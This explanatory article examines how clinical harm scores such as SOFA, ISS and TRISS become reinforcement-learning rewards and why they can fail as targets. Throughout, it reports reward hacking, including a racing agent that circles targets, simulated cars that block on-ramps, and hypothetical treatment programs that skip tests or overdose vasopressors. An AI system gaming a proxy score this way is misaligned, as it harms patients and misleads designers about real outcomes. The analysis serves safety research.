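# Clinical Harm Scales as Reward Signals for AI, and Why Their Validity Can Fail

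## What clinical harm scales measure and how one becomes a reward

A clinical harm scale is a published rule that turns injuries, symptoms or body measurements into a grade, a score or a probability of harm. Doctors, crash investigators and regulators use such scales to describe patients, compare hospitals and test cars. Designers of AI systems also use them to train systems, which learn to raise or lower the score.

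In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) trained a program on the intensive care records of 17,898 patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. For every four hours of recorded time, the program chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. It was rewarded when the patient's Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score fell and penalized when it rose. SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24, where higher is worse. Raghu and colleagues described SOFA as "a proxy for patient health".

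The method behind that program is reinforcement learning. The *state* is the information available at a decision point: here, 48 numbers about the patient, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. The *action* is the choice made there: here, one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. After each action comes a *reward*, which is a single number, and then a new state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of all rewards still to come:

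return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* uses a decision every two hours and sets γ at 0.99, so a reward one day ahead counts for 89% of an immediate one, and a reward a week ahead for 43%.

The designer's idea of a good outcome enters through the reward, because the method itself does not refer to health. A program that maximises a badly chosen reward is therefore still working correctly. The same is true of a planner, such as the software that steers a self-driving car, even if it learns nothing. A planner predicts the consequences of several possible manoeuvres and chooses the one with the lowest cost, where a cost is a reward with the sign reversed.

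### The scales and their first uses

| Scale | Who built it | For what decision | On whose data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) | Joint committee of US physicians and automotive engineers, from 1969 | Classing injuries consistently in crash investigations | Consensus of experts | Ordinal grade for one injury, 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal) |
| Injury Severity Score (ISS) | Baker and colleagues, 1974 | Comparing death rates between groups of casualties | 2,128 road casualties at eight Baltimore hospitals | Sum of three squared AIS grades |
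| Head Injury Criterion (HIC) | Versace, 1971; later a US regulatory limit | Passing or failing a car in a crash test | Cadaver drop tests | Number computed from head acceleration |
| Injury risk functions | NHTSA and other crash researchers | Setting limits for crash-dummy readings | Mostly cadaver tests | Probability of injury |
| SOFA | Working group of European intensive care specialists, 1994–1996 | Describing organ failure over time | Consensus, then 1,449 patients in 40 units | Sum, 0 to 24 |
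| Glucose risk indices | Kovatchev and colleagues, 1990s | Judging a patient's risk of dangerous lows and highs | Glucose readings from people with diabetes | Continuous risk value, usually an average |
| Symptom questionnaires (e.g. PHQ-9 for depression) | Spitzer, Kroenke and Williams (PHQ-9) | Screening patients and tracking severity | About 6,000 US clinic patients (PHQ-9) | Sum of answers, 0 to 27 (PHQ-9) |

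Several of these measures were created to solve a record-keeping problem. *The Abbreviated Injury Scale (1975 Revision)* reports that before the AIS, no single comprehensive rating of tissue damage satisfied both the physicians and the engineers who investigated crashes. In *The Injury Severity Score*, Baker, O'Neill and colleagues (1974) wanted to compare the death rates of groups whose injuries differed. The head criterion derives from a curve that researchers at Wayne State University drew by hand through the results of cadaver drop tests, according to the UBC Wiki.

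An injury risk function takes more statistics. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, set out the procedure in a 1998 report. Researchers expose cadavers to crash conditions, record forces and accelerations, then examine the bodies and grade the injuries by AIS. They sort the tests into two groups, those below AIS 3 (serious) and those at AIS 3 or above, and use logistic regression to fit a curve that gives the probability of the upper group for any reading. When the curve covers a person's worst injury anywhere in the body, the upper group is called MAIS3+. The procedure was meant to let a crash dummy stand in for a person.

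Validity is how far evidence supports a particular use of a score, so a scale can be valid for one use and not for another. *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019) reports that SOFA's developers designed it to describe the complications of critical illness, not to predict outcomes. Doctors now use a change of two points as part of the definition of sepsis, and the European Medicines Agency accepts a change in SOFA as a surrogate for benefit in exploratory drug trials. Using SOFA in trials created a problem that ward charting did not have, because patients who die have no further scores. Unless the analysts decide in advance what value to enter for them, the treatment group with more deaths can look better.

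The evidence also applies to a specific version of the score. Moreno, Vincent and colleagues tested "delta SOFA", a patient's highest score minus the score on admission. It separated patients who died from those who survived with an area under the curve of 0.742, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher value than a randomly chosen survivor. A coin toss would give 0.5. The highest score and the admission score each separated the two groups better than delta SOFA did. The reward in Raghu and colleagues' program uses yet another quantity, the change in score from one four-hour window to the next.

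### Why designers borrow a scale

The most important outcome, whether the patient survives, is observed only once, at the end. Raghu and colleagues' records run from 24 hours before the diagnosis of sepsis to 48 hours after it, which allows up to 18 dosing decisions per patient but only one final outcome, survival or death (2,315 patients died). This makes it hard to tell which doses helped or harmed the patient. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a single final reward makes this assignment of credit harder and increases the amount of data a program needs. Driving is worse in this respect because nearly all journeys end without injury. A score that changes every few hours, or a probability that a simulator can compute for every near miss, gives the program more frequent feedback.

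Hospital records usually contain no explicit reward, so someone has to supply one, as *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) points out. That paper inferred a reward from what clinicians did. But the records do contain most of the measurements needed to calculate a SOFA score. MIMIC-III, the public database that Raghu and colleagues used, covers more than 40,000 intensive care admissions. According to *TECM* (2025), most reinforcement learning research on sepsis treatment bases its reward on discrete states such as the SOFA score.

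Expert approval is another reason to borrow a clinical scale. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* cites experts' recommendation of SOFA as a screening tool when it introduces the score as a reward. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* proposes using the existing criteria for diagnosing sepsis to tell whether a treatment has helped. These are reasonable places to start, and they spare the designer from having to defend a new definition of harm. But screening and diagnosis identify who is ill, while a reward has to measure whether a particular dose helped. The closest official endorsement is the European agency's, which concerns exploratory trials.

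Car engineers have also long worked to proxy targets. The US crash protection rule, *Standard No. 208* in the Code of Federal Regulations, is meant to reduce deaths and the severity of injuries by limiting the forces and accelerations measured in crash-test dummies.

### From published scale to reward

Turning a clinical harm scale into a reward takes five steps: choosing a scale, computing it automatically, reducing it to a single number, weighting that number against other goals, and optimising the result. Each step adds an assumption that the scale's original users did not need to make.

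A designer who uses SOFA as the reward has to assume that the score captures everything important that the program's actions can affect. Clinicians don't need this assumption, because they use SOFA to track organ failure and can monitor everything else separately. The choice also ties the reward to one edition of the scale. In October 2025, intensive care researchers published SOFA-2, the first update in 30 years. According to *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, they drew on 3.34 million patient encounters and revised both the variables and the thresholds. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a simulated environment for training treatment programs, still bases its reward on the original structure.

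Next, software has to calculate the score without a clinician, which takes some improvisation. Wang and colleagues leave out the coagulation component because too many values are missing. For the lungs, they use oxygen saturation instead of the arterial blood ratio in the standard SOFA score, although Lambden and colleagues had judged the evidence for that kind of substitution too weak to recommend it. The software also carries the last value forward between laboratory tests, so the liver component hardly varies for many patients.

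*Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* describes a more thoroughly checked algorithm, which screens out erroneous entries before scoring. The researchers had validated its main components by hand, but not newer ones such as dialysis. Injury scales are converted in a similar way. *About AIS*, a page by AAAM, the association that owns the scale, mentions algorithms that map ordinary hospital diagnosis codes to AIS grades. In comparisons of large groups, random errors mostly cancel out. When the score is a reward, the designer also needs the errors to be independent of the program's actions, because otherwise the program can learn to produce them.

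Combining AIS or SOFA scores into a single number is difficult because both scales are ordinal. Their numbers rank severity, but the steps between them may not be equal, so sums and averages may not be meaningful. Baker and colleagues quote the AIS developers' warning that the relationship between the grades is "almost certainly non-linear", and Baker and colleagues' own data supported it. Casualties whose two worst injuries had grades 5 and 2 died at a different rate from those with grades 4 and 3, although both pairs add up to 7. Squaring the grades before adding them worked better. Grades 5 and 0 and grades 4 and 3 both give 25, and the death rates were 22% and 24%. The ISS formula uses squares because they fit deaths among Baltimore road casualties around 1968, and that fit was good enough for comparing groups.

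SOFA has the same unevenness. MDCalc, a website of clinical calculators, lists mortality by a patient's initial score:

| Initial SOFA score | Mortality |
|---|---|
| 4–5 | 20.2% |
| 6–7 | 21.5% |
| 8–9 | 33.3% |
| 10–11 | 50.0% |
| 12–14 | 95.2% |

Moving from the first band to the second adds 1.3 percentage points, while moving from the fourth to the fifth adds 45. The exact figures would differ in another hospital, but a reward that changes by a fixed amount per point gives these moves roughly equal weight. Wang and colleagues also replace SOFA's steps with smooth curves so that the reward stays informative between thresholds. This helps the learning algorithm, but it creates fractional scores that no clinician has assigned or checked against outcomes.

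The designer's judgement matters most in choosing the weights. Raghu and colleagues subtract 0.125 for each point by which SOFA rises. They add a term between −2 and +2 for blood lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, and a final reward of +15 for survival or −15 for death. They kept the intermediate terms small so that these would not outweigh survival. Ignoring discounting, one percentage point of survival probability adds 0.3 to the expected reward (a hundredth of the 30-point gap between survival and death), which equals 2.4 SOFA points. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same terms with weights of 1 per SOFA point and ±25 at the end, so a percentage point of survival equals half a SOFA point. In the brain injury study, which uses 0.3 and ±50, it equals 3.3.

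The weight on lactate differs even more between designs. If lactate is entered in mmol/L, a rise of 1 lowers the reward as much as a rise of 12 SOFA points in the 2017 design and about 1.5 points in the 2022 one. Raghu and colleagues say they tried several settings before choosing theirs, while in *medDreamer* (2025) clinicians set the constants in advance. Designers of these rewards have to decide how many SOFA points equal a patient's life, which using SOFA to describe a ward never required.

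The intermediate terms can do harm even when their weights are small. An intermediate reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) for some function Φ of the state. Riachi and colleagues observe that the sepsis rewards of Raghu and colleagues do not have this form. The SOFA and lactate terms can therefore change which treatment counts as best, as well as help the program find it sooner.

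The last step, optimisation, relies on the largest assumption. The score is now a proxy reward, a stand-in for something the designer wants but cannot measure directly. Baker and colleagues needed ISS to correlate with death among arriving casualties, whose injuries had not been chosen for their effect on the score. A trained program selects actions *because* they improve the score, so the score must still track harm under that selection, including for actions that are rare or absent in the original data. When it does not, the result is reward hacking, in which the proxy rises while the outcome the designer wants gets worse.

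Trained systems have earned rewards in games without doing the intended task. Riachi and colleagues recount how an agent that received points for hitting targets along a racetrack learned to circle one spot where the targets kept reappearing, and never finished the race. They also describe a hypothetical medical program whose tasks include ordering tests, and which stops ordering blood tests because the results could reveal a worsening infection. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that rewarding only blood pressure targets may lead to harmful overdoses of vasopressors. Both medical examples are expert forecasts and are not based on patient records.

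Some designers now add safeguards for what a SOFA reward can miss. Wang and colleagues subtract a penalty for vasopressor use from their SOFA reward and keep a separate safety count, which rises when lactate reaches 4 mmol/L, oxygen saturation drops to 88%, or the vasopressor dose reaches a ceiling. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) pairs a smoothed SOFA reward with a limit on lactate, explaining that the reward does not fully capture some clinically unstable conditions.

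## Why a scale that predicts harm can fail as a goal

A limit on lactate or vasopressor dose closes one gap in a SOFA reward, but it doesn't settle whether a score's ability to predict death justifies training a program to lower that score. Researchers in educational testing studied a similar question about exam scores decades ago and concluded that predicting an outcome mostly doesn't justify using a score as a target.

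### What a good prediction supports

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that "validity is not a property of the test". Evidence must support a particular interpretation of the score and the actions based on it, and a correlation with some outcome cannot do this alone. The link between SOFA and mortality supports the interpretation that one patient is in more danger than another, but it gives little support for choosing whichever dose lowers the score most.

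In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) proposed matching the evidence to the details of the claim. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, divides the path from observation to decision into four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. For a SOFA reward, scoring converts laboratory values into points. Generalisation is the inference that one set of readings represents the whole four-hour window, and extrapolation is the inference that the points reflect how badly the organs are failing. The implication is that the program should prefer the dose with the largest expected fall in points. Studies of SOFA and mortality provide evidence about extrapolation, but the implication needs evidence about what happens to patients when doses are chosen to lower the score.

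Messick also named two threats to validity that are present in every assessment. A score can miss part of what it should measure, or it can be affected by unrelated factors. For example, pupils who already know an exam passage get higher marks without being better readers. This is measurement error in a survey of many pupils, but a program that searches for high scores can gain reward from it.

Even a direct estimate of the chance of death can fail as a goal. Riachi and colleagues discuss a sepsis program whose reward came from a model that predicted each patient's risk of dying. The model had learned those risks from patients treated by clinicians. If the program chose the doses instead, the same readings could carry a different risk, and the reward would not reflect the difference.

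### Lowering a score without saving anyone

Medical statisticians met the same problem in drug trials. A *surrogate endpoint* is an early measurement that replaces a later outcome, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for judging surrogates, sets out the criteria that the statistician Ross Prentice published in 1989. The surrogate must predict the outcome, a treatment effect on the surrogate must bring an effect on the outcome, and the surrogate must capture all of the treatment's influence. In symbols, the last condition is

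λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S),

where λ is the death rate at time t, S is the surrogate's history and Z is the treatment. Once the surrogate is known, learning which treatment a patient received should add nothing to the forecast.

A marker can predict harm perfectly and still fail as a goal. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have an infection that raises a blood marker from 2 to 10 and then kills them, while the other 900 stay at 2 and live. The marker perfectly separates those who die from those who live. Now suppose everyone takes a drug that clears the marker from the blood but does nothing to the infection. The average reading falls from 2.8 to 2.0, the best possible value, but 100 patients still die. The marker fails Prentice's condition because a reading of 2 means no risk of death without the drug and a 10% risk with it. Detecting this failure requires data on deaths among treated patients,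 because the marker predicts death perfectly in untreated patients.

Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) simulated a less extreme version for cancer screening in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*. In one scenario, screening finds some tumours early that would otherwise have reached an advanced stage, but these tumours are as deadly as if they had been found late. In the lung cancer settings, advanced tumours kill 90% of patients and early ones kill 10%, with two advanced cases for every early one. Out of 300 patients, 190 therefore die. If screening moves 50 of the 200 advanced cases into the early group, advanced cancer falls by a quarter, but 190 patients still die.

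*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways a surrogate can fail to capture a treatment's effect on survival in real trials. The treatment can affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate, such as a lethal side effect. Another factor, such as how advanced the disease was at the start, can affect both the surrogate and survival. Doctors who see a poor reading also often change the treatment, which alters survival. In operable breast cancer, patients whose tumour disappeared before surgery had far better outcomes, yet treatment effects on tumour disappearance explained only about 3% of the variation in treatment effects on longer-term outcomes.

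The second of these mechanisms, a common cause, can mislead a program that learns from hospital records. Riachi and colleagues describe a system that decides when to order blood tests and loses reward when a patient's SOFA score rises. Doctors test the sickest patients most often, and those patients' scores tend to stay high, so frequent testing appears harmful in the records even though ordering a test does not change a patient's organs. They present this as a flaw in the design and did not observe a patient harmed by it.

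Statisticians disagree about the remedy. Buyse and colleagues want evidence from many randomised trials that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on survival. Sasieni and colleagues doubt that this check is reliable, at least for screening. In their simulations, the correlation across trials was 0.61 when the surrogate accounted for the whole benefit and 0.41 when it accounted for none, which is too small a difference to rely on. They recommend causal reasoning backed by separate studies of each way the surrogate could fail. Prentice's criteria offer little alternative, since *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* judges them conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Either remedy requires much more than the mortality studies behind a typical clinical score.

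### When a proxy can be hacked

A drug trial tests one treatment, whereas a learning program searches through a very large number of policies. The theory of reward hacking covers that search. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, with J₁ for the true reward and J₂ for the proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

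J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is *unhackable* relative to the true reward if it never scores the worse of two policies higher, though it may score them equally.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe here as long as they are not worth more in total than any single room it includes. By that standard, everything a harm scale leaves out would have to matter no more in total than the least important thing it counts.

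In general, if the program may choose from all policies, including those that pick actions at random with set probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same return or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so both returns are linear functions of those *visit counts*. Unless the two functions rise in the same direction, some change in the visit counts raises one and lowers the other, and a change of policy can produce it. Restricting the choice to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not help, because that set still leaves room to move in every direction.

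Skalse and colleagues found that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all policies that never randomise. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof needed, which is that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The proof constructs the proxy by adjusting the true reward, but a designer who had the true reward would not need a proxy. The 2026 paper also extends the theory to learned simulators, which can reverse the order of two policies even when the reward is correct. A program that trains on simulated patients therefore faces this risk as well.

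Skalse and colleagues call the definition of hackability behind their theorem "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks just one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. They also note that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-built proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

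Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from how designers choose proxies. A designer pictures ordinary behaviour and picks a number that goes with good results there. Call the ordinary behaviour the *base policy*, the true reward R and the proxy R̃. The proxy is *r-correlated* if r is above zero in

r = E[ (R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ(R̃) × (R − mean of R)/σ(R) ].

Here E is the average over the states and actions that the base policy visits, σ is a standard deviation, and the means also come from the base policy. For each ordinary decision, the formula multiplies how far the proxy is above or below its mean by how far the true reward is above or below its own, then averages the products. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less *true* reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*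 (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

A high correlation between a proxy and the true reward can disappear. In an invented example, the proxy is the fall in a severity score and the true reward is the gain in health.

| Treatment | Share of ordinary decisions | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Ineffective | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
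| Cosmetic (improves only the reading) | 1% | 2 or 3 | 0 or −1 |

The four combinations in the last row are equally common. Under ordinary care the correlation is 0.83, which most clinical researchers would consider strong. A program that maximises the proxy gives every patient the cosmetic treatment. The average proxy rises from 0.52 to 2.5, the average true reward falls from 0.49 to −0.5, and the correlation among the program's own decisions is exactly zero. The original 0.83 was correct for ordinary care, where the cosmetic treatment was too rare to affect the figure much.

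Laidlaw and colleagues observed this pattern in a traffic simulator, where average speed was the proxy for short journeys. The trained cars blocked a motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely but the cars on the ramps never arrived.

They also proved a limit on the damage. For any policy π that takes only actions the base policy sometimes takes,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

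Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from ordinary ones, and it grows quickly when the policy makes something rare much more common. For the all-cosmetic policy, χ² is 99. The proxy gain of 3.68 is smaller than the penalty of 5.55, so the formula guarantees only that the true loss is at most 2.25 standard deviations. The actual loss is 1.94. A more modest policy raises effective treatments to 70%, cuts ineffective ones to 29% and leaves cosmetic ones at 1%. Its χ² is 0.17, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.18. With the same proxy and correlation, the outcome depends on how far the program moves from ordinary care. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this bound into a training penalty and tested it in simulation.

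### Equal averages on an ordinal scale

Even when everyone agrees about the injuries, the ranking of two policies can reverse depending on the numbers assigned to the injury grades. Suppose one driving policy leaves every casualty with a single injury of AIS grade 3, while another leaves half with a single injury of grade 1 and half with one of grade 5. The mean grade is 3 in both cases, so a planner that minimises it scores the policies equally. But AIS is ordinal, so any other increasing set of numbers expresses the same order, and some sets would favour the first policy while others would favour the second.

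| Numbers assigned to grades 1 to 6 | Everyone at grade 3 | Half at 1, half at 5 | Policy with less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 | 9 | 13 | Everyone at grade 3 |
| 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 4 | Half at 1, half at 5 |

The second row uses the squares from the Injury Severity Score, but the definition of AIS gives no reason to prefer it to the third row. The two rows rank this pair of policies in opposite orders, so they form a hackable pair as Skalse and colleagues define it, even though both come from the same published scale.

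All numberings of the grades favour the same policy only when that policy leaves no more people at or above any grade than the other does. Neither policy here meets that condition, because the first leaves more people at grade 3 or above and the second leaves more at grade 5. Minimising MAIS3+ casualties avoids averaging grades, but it still numbers them, with 0 for grades 1 and 2 and 1 for every higher grade. A planner with that objective chooses the policy that leaves half the casualties with critical injuries. Whether that is the right choice depends on how much worse a critical injury is than a serious one, which someone has to decide before the optimisation starts.

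### Rewarding a level or a change

After choosing the reward values, the designer still has to decide when to give them. One option is to give a reward at every step according to the patient's current state. Suppose each step in a stable but ill state earns 0.1, curing the patient earns 5 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. An immediate cure returns 5, while holding the patient stable for 17 steps and then curing them returns 5.79. Delaying the cure increases the return whenever the per-step reward for stability exceeds (1 − γ) times the reward for the cure, which is only 0.05 here. Without discounting, any positive reward for stability is enough. Later experiments on hospital records found programs that gained reward from stability.

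A penalty at every step has the opposite fault. If the penalty equals the current SOFA score, a patient who stays at 10 for 18 steps accumulates 180, and one who dies after two steps at 10 accumulates 20. Unless the designer adds a penalty of more than 160 for death, the early death ranks higher.

Paying for the *change* in score removes both incentives, because the intermediate values cancel. A patient who goes from 8 to 11 to 6 earns −3 and then +5, a total of 2. A patient who goes from 8 to 7 to 6 also earns 2. Only the start and the end count, so a program gains nothing by letting a patient worsen in order to collect the recovery. At the weight Raghu and colleagues chose, even a fall from 24 to 0 is worth only 3, the same as ten percentage points of survival. (With γ below 1 the cancellation is not quite exact, and each intermediate score keeps a small weight of about 1 − γ.)

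Other parts of that reward do not cancel. In the formula given by Riachi and colleagues, the lactate term passes each change through the function tanh, which flattens large changes. Suppose lactate jumps by 2 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 0.5 in each of the next four. The jump lowers the reward by 2 × tanh(2) = 1.93, and the four falls raise it by 8 × tanh(0.5) = 3.70. Lactate is back at its starting value, but the program has gained 1.77 before discounting, about the same reward as for raising the chance of survival by six percentage points. The cycle could then repeat. This arithmetic doesn't show whether any combination of fluid and vasopressor could produce such a cycle in a patient.

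The safe form for intermediate rewards, γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), rules out such loops. It comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which calls the function Φ a *potential*. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(first state) remains, and no action can influence it. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about how actions change the state, any other added reward may make a worse policy look optimal. They traced some well-known failures of added rewards to terms without this form.

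A designer could use SOFA this way by setting Φ to the negative of the score times a weight, and to zero at discharge or death. If the designer forgets the zero, the final score stays in the sum and the program is rewarded for both survival and a low SOFA score at the end, which can conflict.

The theorem assumes that the original reward is correct and concerns the best possible policy. It does not guarantee that a program trained on a limited set of records will find that policy. Adding SOFA in the safe form can speed up learning but cannot change what counts as a good result. Anyone who wants organ failure to count in itself, alongside survival, would have to include it in the original reward, where the theorem offers no protection against the score's flaws.

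### When a flawed proxy is still the better choice

The obvious alternative is to reward survival alone, which Riachi and colleagues consider simpler and less prone to misspecification. But feedback is then rare, which slows learning and makes estimates of a policy's value noisier. For these reasons, a flawed proxy can be the better choice, and a rough calculation shows when.

Suppose two treatments have death rates of about 12% and 13%, close to the rate in Raghu and colleagues' records. With 400 patients per treatment, a comparison of deaths has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, more than twice the 1-point difference. Now suppose a score, converted into the same units, has a third of that standard error but misjudges the difference by a fixed half point. Its typical total error is 0.9 points, so it is the better guide. With 40,000 patients per treatment, the typical errors are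 0.2 points for deaths and 0.5 for the score, so deaths are the better guide. The two methods are equally accurate at about 7,800 patients per treatment. More data reduces random error but not the score's fixed bias, so the case for a proxy is strongest when outcome data are scarce.

In medicine, accepting a less direct measure to get a faster result has sometimes been worthwhile. For early HER2-positive breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues combined eight trials with 21,480 patients and found that treatment effects on survival without recurrence explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. It took about six years for one in five patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for one in five to die, so using survival without recurrence as a surrogate could halve the wait for a result.

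But this calculation compares two fixed treatments. A program compares many and keeps those with the highest scores, which tend to be the ones whose benefit the score overstates most. The half-point bias is then replaced by the largest bias among the treatments searched. When the reward is survival, selection can also pick treatments that did well by luck, though more data will show which ones did. So the reply holds best when the program chooses from a few familiar actions, trials have shown that changing the score with *those* actions changes the outcome, and enough deaths or recoveries are still recorded to check the final policy.

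Even a well-tested link between a measure and an outcome can weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in survival effects when doctors had only one family of drugs to offer next. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. Buyse and colleagues cite the growing choice of later treatments as a reason such links weaken.

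## What trauma scores leave out

Trauma scores are fixed formulas, so anyone can work out by hand how an optimiser (a program that searches for the best score) could exploit their gaps. The exploits in this section are calculations of this kind, and no trained system produced them. Dehouche (2022), in *The injury severity score: an operations perspective*, used ISS as a decision rule to rank patients in a simulated waiting line, but the simulation involved no learning. ISS's performance against two rival formulas depended on the patients' mix of injuries.

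### From injuries to a score

To assign AIS grades, a trained coder reads the records, usually after the patient has gone home or died, and looks up each injury in a dictionary of more than a thousand entries, which give the injury's type, location and severity. The experts who set the severity grades based them mainly on threat to life. They also considered tissue damage, lasting impairment and length of treatment, but nobody has fixed how much weight each of these carries. *Same Abbreviated Injury Scale Values May Be Associated with Different Risks* (Rau, Wu and colleagues, 2017) quotes the scale's 2005 edition as saying that the dimensions of severity "have not been explicitly determined".

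AAAM's *AIS FAQ's* reserves grade 6 for specific injuries rather than for deaths, so a patient who dies of a grade 4 injury keeps a grade of 4. The original scale did give codes 6 to 9 to anyone who died within 24 hours, but Baker and colleagues dropped those codes because they wanted to measure death rates at each grade. That was the right choice for their purpose, but if the scale is used as a reward, death adds no penalty beyond the one for the injury that caused it, and a program treating patients would gain nothing by saving them.

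To compute ISS, a registry takes the worst grade in each of six body regions (head or neck, face, chest, abdomen, limbs and pelvis, and skin) and adds the squares of the three highest. Baker and colleagues' example is a patient with a torn aorta (5), several broken long bones (4) and bleeding behind the abdomen (3), who scores 25 + 16 + 9 = 50. The New Injury Severity Score (NISS), from 1997, uses the three worst injuries even if they are in the same region. Under both scores, any grade 6 injury sets the total to 75, which is also the score for three grade 5 injuries.

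| Injuries | ISS | NISS |
|---|---|---|
| One AIS 5 head injury | 25 | 25 |
| AIS 4 head injury and AIS 3 chest injury | 25 | 25 |
| AIS 4 head injury alone | 16 | 16 |
| Two AIS 4 head injuries | 16 | 32 |
| AIS 4 head injury and AIS 1 ankle sprain | 17 | 17 |
| AIS 6 injury, with or without others | 75 | 75 |

TRISS, the Trauma and Injury Severity Score, converts ISS into a probability of survival. It adds the patient's age and the Revised Trauma Score (RTS), which runs from 0 to 7.84 and combines consciousness, blood pressure and breathing rate on arrival. For blunt injuries, one widely used version is

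b = −0.4499 + 0.8085 × RTS − 0.0835 × ISS − 1.7430 × A,

survival probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵇ),

where A is 0 below the age of 55 and 1 from 55 onwards. A 54-year-old with an ISS of 25 and normal vital signs has a predicted survival of 98%. A year later, the same person with the same injuries would have 89%.

Unlike ISS, TRISS uses blood pressure, which treatment can change. If the younger patient arrives with a systolic pressure of 75, predicted survival is 93%. A vasopressor that raises the pressure to 90 before anyone measures it returns the prediction to 98%, whether or not the bleeding has stopped. The coefficients also become outdated. The original model was based on outcomes from the late 1980s, and MDedge's *Study Sounds Death Knell for TRISS* reports an analysis of three trauma databases in which death rates had doubled since then.

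### Equal scores and unequal death rates

Baker and colleagues squared the grades partly because equal totals then went with similar death rates, as in the first two patterns in the table of injuries. Russell, Halcomb and colleagues (2004), in *Differences in mortality predictions between injury severity score triplets*, checked this on 5,946 patients admitted to one trauma service between 1995 and 2002. Twelve ISS values in their data came from two different combinations of grades, and for six of the twelve the death rates differed significantly. Five of the pairs were:

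| ISS | Grades | Deaths | Grades | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5, 0, 0 | 20.6% | 4, 3, 0 | 0% |
| 27 | 5, 1, 1 | 28.6% | 3, 3, 3 | 7.4% |
| 33 | 5, 2, 2 | 6.7% | 4, 4, 1 | 50% |
| 34 | 5, 3, 0 | 45.2% | 4, 3, 3 | 4.3% |
| 41 | 5, 4, 0 | 60% | 4, 4, 3 | 11.1% |

The conflict with the 1974 result may arise partly because Baker and colleagues counted people who were dead on arrival. But Dehouche points out that two score combinations with the same ISS of 34 already had different death rates in the 1974 data, 59% and 43%.

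Some of Russell and colleagues' groups were probably small, and the reversed pair at a score of 33 looks like noise. In *Different AIS triplets*, Aharonson-Daniel, Giveon and colleagues (2006) repeated the comparison on 35,827 patients at ten hospitals and found no reversal. At every shared score, the group with the higher top grade had 2.3 to 7.4 times the odds of death. The same pattern held for NISS.

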